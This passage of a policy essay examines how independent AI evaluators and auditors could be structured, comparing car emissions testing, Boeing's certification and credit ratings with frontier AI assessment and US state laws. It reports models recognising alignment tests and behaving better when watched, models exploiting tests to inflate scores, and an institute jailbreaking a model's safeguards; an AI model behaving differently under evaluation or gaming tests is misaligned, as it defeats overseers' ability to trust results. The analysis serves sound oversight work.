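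For many years, carmakers seeking type approval chose which national authority to apply to, chose and paid the laboratory, and supplied the test car. The process was therefore less independent than it sounds, even though an outsider had to approve the car before anyone could buy it. It was much like the old arrangement in Gujarat, except that makers could also choose their regulator. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, estimated that new European cars' real carbon dioxide emissions were about 9 percent above the official figures in 2001 and 42 percent above them in 2015. Makers could legally create much of that gap by preparing cars to do well under the exact conditions of the test.

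The American system resembles the Gujarat experiment in one respect, because the government picks the cars it checks. Its weakness is that a dangerous model can be on the road for months before an outsider tests it, and NHTSA tests only a small share of models against any given standard. It is hard to tell which system produces safer cars, because Americans and Europeans drive different vehicles on different roads.

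The EU has since combined the two approaches. Under rules that took effect in September 2020, each country must also test cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before. For a country with 2.8 million new registrations, that means at least 70 tests. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

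Even the United States requires emissions approval before a car is sold. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies each model based largely on the maker's own test results and repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed in the US from the 2009 model year and also had type approval in Europe.

The official emissions test was public and always the same. The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the speed, the running time and a steering wheel that hardly moved, and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

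Official rechecks of the kind that worked in Gujarat failed with Volkswagen's diesels because the government laboratories repeated the same test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed on the rollers at the California regulator's laboratory. The ICCT had expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and hoped to use them as a good example, and it had not suspected fraud.

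The university published its results in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit the cheating until September 2015. It first blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California then tested again and still found excessive emissions. Volkswagen confessed only when the regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels. The researchers had found the discrepancy, but only an authority that could keep cars off the market got an explanation. In Europe, the Commission's research centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars far exceeded emissions limits on the road, but European authorities did not uncover the software.

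The standard was public, nobody had changed it to suit Volkswagen, and the government laboratories had no stake in whether the cars passed. The university used a different method. After the scandal, the EPA told carmakers it might test cars under any conditions drivers would normally encounter, and the EU added road tests in 2017. Unpredictable tests are harder to cheat, but varying the conditions makes it more difficult to compare cars. A regulator can keep the fixed test for the published figure and use varied tests to check whether that figure holds outside the laboratory.

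### Boeing's delegated certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets public rules for airliner design, but it has too few engineers to check every part of every design. The law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, the employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf used to report to the FAA. Since 2009, Boeing has appointed and managed them itself.

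The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS relied on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful it had become.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in about four seconds. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the delegated employees who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

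This was self-assessment against public criteria, but the approvals carried the regulator's authority, so an airline or passenger would have taken them for an outsider's judgement. The arrangement can work, since aviation became much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated heavily, and a company's engineers know its designs best. But the regulator has to know which decisions to keep for itself, and the FAA could not judge that well for MCAS without information that Boeing held.

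In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and made managers who interfere with their work subject to fines. By then, the FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the other weeks. If the two found defects at very different rates, the FAA would have a fairly direct measure of how strict Boeing's inspectors were.

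The evaluators now working inside AI companies came from outside, but it matters just as much who can appoint, direct and remove them.

### More independence for higher stakes

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, takes a graduated approach. It applies to equipment such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Each safety function has a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. A function that operates only in an emergency may fail between one time in 10 and one in 100 at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 only between one time in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Under the 2010 edition, the assessor of the design must be more independent as the level rises:

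| Level | Minimum assessor | If the design is unusually new or complex |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person | The same |
| SIL 2 | An independent person | An independent department |
| SIL 3 | An independent department | An independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation | The same |

This avoids the cost of an outside assessment for every minor device. It also treats inexperience as a reason for more independence, which seems right, because engineers working on an unfamiliar design are more likely to share a mistaken assumption. By analogy, a frontier AI model would need assessment by an independent organisation at anything above the lowest levels. The analogy is limited because nobody can yet estimate such a model's rate of dangerous failures nearly as precisely as a SIL specifies it.

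An "independent organisation" can belong to the same company if it has separate management and resources. The table also omits who chooses and pays the assessor. The auditors in Gujarat submitted false reports even though they were separate firms and so would have qualified at SIL 4.

### Terms for AI evaluators

AI evaluators have tried to write down the conditions they need. The main attempt is AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The edition cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) was still version 1, updated on 4 December 2025.

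Under AEF-1, an evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and should ideally have access to its internals. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must also control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented. Other provisions cover conflicts of interest, transparency and sensitive information.

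SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it follows the standard. That account is a self-assessment, though against a public, versioned standard. SecureBio's practices go further than the recommendations for outside testing in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026).

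| | SecureBio's practice | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Asks for near-final models, and for versions without safety filters or safety training; reports any shortfall | Provides the model's reasoning traces where evaluators need them to look for deception |
| Methods | SecureBio decides | Evaluators match the set-up to the claim; OpenAI asks for at least one baseline run through its Codex software |
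| Payment | Sometimes accepts money for costs; never lets funding depend on the result; discloses it | Not covered |
| Publication | Publishes its own report or statement where disclosure is appropriate; developers can't remove bad results | Recommends what to report, but gives no right to publish |

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, gives outsiders a smaller role. In the process it describes, a developer's internal team assesses a model's dangerous capabilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders can confirm a claim, add an independent method or supply missing expertise "where appropriate", and the developer may choose when and in how much depth they do this. Under AEF-1, the evaluator would decide the scope. An outsider who only confirms selected claims may never examine the weakest part of the safety case, even if their work is excellent.

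An outsider who sets up a test badly can make a dangerous model look harmless. When the UK's AI Security Institute increased a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a hacking test, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. In its playbook, OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to describe such results as lower bounds. A flawed test can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR disqualified successes that came from exploiting the test.

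Evaluators who all follow the developer's advice on set-up could miss whatever that set-up hides. But an evaluator can accept a developer's help without becoming lenient. The AI Security Institute used OpenAI's Codex to build a tool for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards, and used it to get the model to produce forbidden hacking material across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

Access to reasoning traces matters because an AI model may recognise a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody programmed it to. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, created a situation in which GPT-5.5 understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove an ability or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of these cases its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition. Its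 good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act in situations that don't look like tests, and an evaluator who saw only the answers would not have known that.

SecureBio guards against a related problem by keeping some of its questions entirely private and comparing a model's results on them with its results on the rest. It gives developers summary scores so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks.

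Publication terms are the most contentious. SecureBio lets a developer see a report in advance and point out confidential business information. SecureBio then removes that information from the public version and explains whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, within weeks of Anthropic and OpenAI promising to embed evaluators, there were tensions over what outsiders may publish. Anthropic held a veto over METR's May review, which shows how much control a contract can give a company, even if the company never uses it.

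Kalkar and colleagues would let companies respond to findings but not suppress them. If a company refused to hand over information, an arbitration body would decide whether it had to. "Insufficient evidence" would also count as a valid finding, because otherwise a company could hide the records most likely to reveal a problem and receive a report that mentions none. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would receive a structured statement with the overall result and its limits. This would protect trade secrets, but outside researchers often couldn't check the reasoning, which they can do when an evaluator publishes in full.

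### Who pays the evaluator

AEF-1 allows evaluators to take money from a developer under some conditions, and SecureBio does so for some of its work. Payment for costs is safer than payment that depends on the result, but the evaluator still has an incentive to please the developer in order to be rehired. In Gujarat, the auditor's fee didn't formally have to depend on the findings for this incentive to exist, because a plant could hire someone else the next year.

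Kalkar and colleagues point to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received the highest grade. More systematic evidence comes from a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, which compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

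OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath test, held most of its problems and solutions, and controlled when Epoch AI could disclose the funding. In January 2025, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged that the group should have been more open with its contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Outsiders can't easily rely on such a promise because they can't read its terms or check whether it was kept.

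Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch AI later published a score for the released o3 that was far below OpenAI's original figure, so taking the money evidently didn't stop it from reporting an unwelcome result. But the arrangement made people doubt a benchmark that was otherwise among the more careful ones. Prompt disclosure would have answered the complaint about secrecy, though not the complaint that OpenAI had the questions. SecureBio's rule against giving developers the solutions to its private tests addresses that second complaint better, but Epoch AI has applied such a rule only to the problems it withholds from OpenAI.

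Several proposals would end direct payments from companies to their evaluators. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together its founding members to provide the first money. Evaluators would depend less on any one company but would still depend on the developers as a group. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta funded the board through an irrevocable trust, with an initial $130 million over six years, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue.

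Their own plan is closer to the Gujarat experiment. The law would require companies to pay into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluator. Evaluators would bid with a written test plan, and the administrator would consider their competence before their price. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a friendlier one. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

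Evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable verdict or for finding more failures. The Gujarat scheme went further and paid for accuracy, which was possible because a second measurement of the same chimney closely approximated the right answer. A second laboratory could check a benchmark score in the same way. It could not check METR's judgement that Anthropic's risk was very low, because a second opinion that differed might be the wrong one.

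A lottery is also harder to run when there are few candidates. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the study area in the first year, but the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found this pool overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. Many of these people know one another and think about AI risk in similar ways, so an evaluator with no financial conflict might still overlook the same things as the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. That would weaken some personal loyalties but shrink the pool further in the short term.

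### Designing a test and being able to run it

An evaluator that chooses its own questions and takes no money from the developer may still need someone else's help to run the test. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers (design authority) from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test requires (infrastructure authority).

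Adan and colleagues applied this distinction to 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In four, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design, and Africans contributed at most data, labour or some of the tasks. In five, Africans led the design, but three of these projects relied on other people's infrastructure and two ran no models. In the remaining three, Africans led the design and at least partly controlled the infrastructure. The researchers classified only two projects as having high independence: a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African project on detecting sentiment in text.

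More computing power would not always solve the problem. Sunbird's study used only about 20 hours of processor time on advanced chips. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, but researchers in Barcelona designed it and did the analysis. The African co-authors received credit for collecting images.

The main pattern Adan and colleagues emphasise, that control over design alone never produced more than "partial" independence, is less informative than it looks because, as they acknowledge, it is partly built into their definitions. They define "partial" as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone could withdraw, and "high" as also controlling how the test is carried out. A project that controlled only the design therefore could not have scored higher than "partial". They also counted charitable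 grants as the evaluator's own resources, though grants run out too.

The evidence from government institutes is more interesting because most of the participants come from rich countries. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the ten-member network that later wrote the guidance on automated evaluation. In each test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labelling answers in Kiswahili to designing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the tests. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national income alone can't explain which institutes ran the models. Either country may have chosen its role, and the published reports may leave out some of what they did.

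This division of work may affect the quality of the results. In the test of AI agents, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the lead institutes controlled the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this arrangement caused the errors. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring.

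Well-funded evaluators face a similar problem with closed models. The AI Security Institute needed OpenAI to provide the Astra models with their safeguards off for its Zero Energy test, and Epoch AI relies on OpenAI's servers to run FrontierMath on the company's closed models. Adan and colleagues want developers to offer renewable access lasting several years, so that evaluators can repeat a test on the next model. An evaluator with access to only one release can publish a highly critical report but can't check whether the developer fixed the problem.

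## What evidence does each arrangement produce?

Most people who rely on an assessment see only the resulting document. Each arrangement in the grid tends to produce a different kind of document, and readers can check some kinds much more easily than others.

| Who grades, and against what | Document | What a good result supports | What a reader can't check | Comparable across companies and years? | Time and confidentiality |
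|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, against its own criteria | System card or risk report | The developer ran these tests and stands behind this account | What the developer left out; most of the raw evidence | Barely across companies; across years only if the criteria stayed the same | Little extra time; no secrets leave the company |
| The maker, against a public standard | Declaration of conformity | The maker claims to meet a named edition | Whether the maker tested properly, until somebody retests | Yes, within an edition | Quick; few secrets leave the company |
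| An outsider, against the developer's criteria | Review letter | Someone with less at stake found the argument sound | Redacted evidence; whatever the developer never showed the reviewer | Poorly, because each letter addresses a different argument | Weeks to months; the reviewer sees secrets that the public doesn't |
| An outsider, against a public standard | Test report or certificate | This version met this edition on this date | Whether the product in use matches the tested one | Yes, within an edition | Days to many months; the laboratory sees the product and the public gets a short record |

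System cards can be hard to place in one category because some include an outsider's findings. METR drafted summaries of its evaluations for Anthropic's system cards on Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could review and edit each summary before METR signed off on it. The summaries are therefore weaker evidence of METR's opinion than a text that Anthropic could not edit.

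In a declaration of conformity, a maker states that its product meets a named standard, as US car makers do. The declaration is useful mainly because others can test the product and prove the maker wrong. No developer can yet declare that its model's catastrophic risk is within a public limit, because no public standard sets one.

Review letters can disclose doubts that a developer would probably not publish. In its November letter, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The letter came with a longer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this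 evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR about what the missing evidence shows.

The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also took the time of the roughly 15 Anthropic employees interviewed for it. The November result is hard to compare with other reviews. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 in September, it did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

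A test report records what a laboratory measured, and a certificate adds a decision that the product meets the standard. These documents are the easiest to compare, but they cover only what the standard covers, so Volkswagen's diesels could have valid approvals while exceeding emissions limits on the road. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that could eventually produce comparable reports on ordinary AI systems. It has standard interview questions, a matrix of good practices for each stage of a system's life, and a report template borrowed from accounting. Kim and colleagues tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. Two trials by the designers can't show that independent assessors would give the same system the same rating.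 The paper also counts anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system as a third party, which could include a colleague from another department.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or assessors they select. This slightly overstates the case, because government institutes also run their own tests, though they too rely on developers for access.

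### Why the same "pass" carries different weight

Suppose developers make 1,000 safety claims, 900 true and 100 false. All the numbers here are invented. A self-assessor passes 99 percent of the true claims and 60 percent of the false ones. An outsider with good access passes 95 percent of the true claims and 15 percent of the false ones. With poor access, the same outsider still passes 95 percent of the true claims but passes 50 percent of the false ones.

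| Grader (invented rates) | True claims passed | False claims passed | Chance that a passed claim is true | Chance that a failed claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessor | 891 | 60 | 94% | 82% |
| Outsider with good access | 855 | 15 | 98% | 65% |
| Outsider with poor access | 855 | 50 | 94% | 53% |

For the self-assessor, the chance that a passed claim is true is

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60) = 0.891 / 0.951 ≈ 94%

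A reader who knew nothing about the test would already have given each claim a 90 percent chance of being true, so the self-assessor's pass adds little. The outsider's pass raises the chance to 98 percent, and only 1.7 percent of the claims the outsider passes are false, compared with 6.3 percent for the self-assessor. The difference is larger for more doubtful claims. If only half of the claims were true, a pass from the self-assessor would raise the chance to 62 percent, and a pass from the outsider with good access would raise it to 86 percent.

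Poor access removes most of the benefit of outside evaluation, even if the evaluator is independent. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that evaluators such as Apollo Research, METR and CAISI currently lack the time and access for rigorous testing. If so, some passes from outside evaluators may be little better as evidence than passes from the developer's own tests.

A fail from a self-assessor is more informative than one from an independent evaluator, because self-assessors rarely fail a claim that is true. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" rating of its own Astra models.

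Nobody seems to have measured any of these rates for AI safety claims. Measuring them would require a set of claims that somebody had already shown to be true or false by other means. METR has agreed with most of the conclusions it graded for Anthropic, but that doesn't show how many false conclusions it would have accepted.

The pollution audits in Gujarat come closest to a measurement. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the particulate limit, but about 59 percent were over it, so the auditors must have passed at least 88 percent of the plants that broke the limit (52 / 59 ≈ 0.88). That rate is worse than the invented self-assessor's, although the auditors were outsiders. If the 80 percent cut in false passes under the reformed terms also held for particulates, the rate would have fallen to around 18 percent.

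Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and measuring how often auditors agree. This would reveal careless work but could miss mistakes that both auditors make. They also want independent teams to attack the auditing tools, for example by faking records or setting up a hidden AI system. Evaluators could extend this idea by planting known faults in a model or its paperwork and counting how many the auditors miss, which would measure the false-pass rate directly.

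### How deep an audit goes

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show readers how much an auditor had seen. In their terms, "black-box" access means sending a model prompts and reading the outputs, "gray-box" access adds some of the internals, and "white-box" access includes everything, even the weights.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
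|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with its filters on and off; a few internal documents; some interviews | Most of what the company states | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and decisions; full safety arguments; staff from several departments | That the parts it didn't sample resemble those it did, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
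| AAL-3, high | White-box access to every model; training data; any process or decision, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; inspections at short notice by several teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat and the cryptography is sound | Possibly late 2027 |

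They called AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and AAL-4 "infeasible today", and the 2027 dates depended on heavy investment starting soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

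The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most at present. An AAL-1 auditor can find obvious gaps and dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. An AAL-2 auditor also re-runs a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model it examined is the one in use, so it can catch a developer that reports only its best results. It would probably still miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

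METR's recent work seems to fall on both sides of that line. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic and had ten business days of access to the model, which resembles AAL-1. Its autumn study involved months of work and many interviews, which is closer to AAL-2. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

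An AAL describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, but it is easy to misread as a safety grade. A company could receive an AAL-3 finding that its safeguards are terrible. An AAL also doesn't set the audit criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Two AAL-2 audits could therefore be equally thorough and still not be comparable.

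A more basic objection is that no amount of access can prove that nothing is missing. An employee could switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues accept that this problem is inherently hard. They propose paying whistleblowers and tracking how a company uses its computing power, so that a large hidden project would leave some of that power unaccounted for. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions if a company withholds material without a good reason.

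Deeper access also makes leaks more likely. Proposed safeguards include vetting auditors, dividing the most sensitive material among them, and using secure computing environments that hide the model from the auditor and the test from the developer. Vetting could start now, but trials of the secure environments have so far involved only small systems not used in production.

Audits can also turn into box-ticking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals general, letting the methods change quickly, and creating a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. They concede that creating this body could take time because it needs legislation.

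One route to the higher levels is to place auditors inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to start now with three areas: how they monitor AI agents used internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. Two academics interviewed by the *Scientific American* journalist Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* expect embedded auditors to adopt the company's point of view. One of them, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, also thinks auditors need access to people more than to a million documents, which is an argument for having them on site. Brundage and colleagues note that the US already embeds supervisors in its most important banks and in nuclear power plants. However, those supervisors work for the government, so the precedent is weak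 evidence about evaluators whom the company can ask to leave.

Embedded auditors may also see better behaviour from a model than other users do. Krywko reports an August study in which the AI laboratory Transluce gave models the same task but varied whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An auditor with an employee's account could trigger the same caution. Apollo Research (2026) argues that models' ability to recognise tests is a reason to give evaluators white-box access.

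In January, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could undermine an audit through very sophisticated scheming. That assumption needs rechecking after eleven months of rapid progress. Brundage also co-founded an institute that aims to make such audits universal (Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*), and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI.

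### When a result expires

METR (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The observations dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier, and concerned an early snapshot of the model. In the meantime, METR had finished its longer study of Anthropic, which used much more internal information, and it referred readers to that study instead. The September findings were still valid for the snapshot, but applying them to the released model requires evidence that the two are similar enough.

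For findings to lapse when conditions change, as Brundage and colleagues want, a certificate has to define in advance which changes are big enough to require a new review. They admit that nobody agrees yet on how big that is. A reasonable list of events that should suspend a result until someone has reviewed it would include these:

- The developer changes the model's weights, even through a little extra training.
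- The developer changes the system around the model, such as its instructions, filters, tools or memory.
- The model gets a riskier use, such as running the company's own research, or goes to customers with fewer safeguards.
- Someone finds a way to get much better performance out of the same model.
- An incident contradicts the finding.
- Someone finds an error in the test, or its questions leak into training data.
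- Someone steals the weights and can run the model without its safeguards.

Developers learn of most changes to their models before anyone else does, so they would have to be required to report them. A new edition of the standard, by contrast, leaves the old result correct for the old edition, so that result should become "historical", as old encryption certificates do.

Findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability need the shortest expiry dates, although they are the ones developers most want to keep quoting. A tester with a better tool or a larger budget may overturn them, even if the model hasn't changed. By contrast, if a tester shows that a model can break into a hardened network, that remains true of the tested set-up.

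Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough review once or twice a year for slow-changing matters such as governance, with further reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of how the model behaves in use. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to work continuously and report at least quarterly. Even quarterly reports could be too slow for individual models, since METR published its summaries for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 only 69 days apart. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) also argue for ongoing evaluation of AI across the private and public sectors, and that existing US law provides a basis for it.

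### What only the developer can see

Developers have evidence that no outsider could produce later, such as how a model behaved early in training, what went wrong in versions they abandoned, and which near misses occurred when their own staff used the model. Although the Frontier Model Forum represents developers, it is right that outside assessments should complement internal work and can't replace it. A company that stopped testing its own models would discover many problems too late, and outside evaluators would have much less to examine.

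Anthropic argues that publishing all of this evidence could help malicious actors or reveal trade secrets, so it wants evaluators to study it and publish their reasoned conclusions instead.

Outside evaluators already build on developers' self-assessments. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR ran a few tests of its own but could hardly have repeated all 212 benchmarks in ten business days. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, then requested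 and received more evidence.

The best example is Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number but gave little idea of how close it was to two. This matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress.

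According to Bot Mutiny, METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR needed Anthropic's own index of its models' abilities to produce the 1.9 figure, but without METR the public would have had only the statement "not yet by a factor of 2".

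An outsider can check a developer's evidence in several ways, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the limits of each. Repeating a test can reveal mistakes in how the developer ran it, but requires a nearly identical model and full documentation. Reviewing the test's design can show that it measures the wrong thing, but won't catch mistakes made while running it. Reviewing the whole safety argument can reveal gaps in the reasoning, but the documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

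In the invented example, suppose the outsider with good access checks only the 951 claims that the self-assessor has passed. If the two make their mistakes independently, the outsider passes about 846 true claims and 9 false ones, so 99 percent of the claims that pass both checks are true. An outsider with poor access passes 30 false claims, which lowers the share to about 97 percent. The gain is smaller if the outsider relies on the developer's data without checking it, because a mistake in the data will then affect both assessments. Re-running even a small sample of the developer's tests would make such shared mistakes less likely, provided the outsider chose the sample after the developer had committed to its results.

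## Which arrangement do laws and agreements now require?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. On the main safety questions, however, the auditor will check whether a developer followed its own framework. California and New York don't require an outside evaluator, and the White House has asked for one only through a voluntary agreement. EU law sometimes requires an outside body to apply public criteria, but not for frontier models.

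### California and New York

The three state laws cover mostly the same companies. Most of their duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

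This gives "catastrophe" a fixed, public meaning, which makes claims about it somewhat easier to compare. But the laws leave developers to define the maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and which capabilities make a model too dangerous to release.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
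| Who grades | The developer | The developer | The developer, then an outside auditor every year |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What the public sees | The framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

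The California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards and its use of third parties. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it may lawfully report that none were.

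The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026 and that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. The act doesn't currently require an audit, though the office may consider additional reporting requirements.

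Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a developer has followed its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A dishonest system card could therefore break the law. But without an auditor, the state would probably learn of the dishonesty only through an employee or an incident.

California and New York exempt the incident reports from public-records laws, so the public won't see them. Both states will instead publish yearly summaries that don't identify the companies, California starting in January 2027 and New York in January 2028.

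All three laws let developers revise their own criteria. After a material change, a developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need to give advance notice, number the versions, keep the old text online or re-score earlier models. Anthropic's policy is stricter about notice and record-keeping than any of these laws.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

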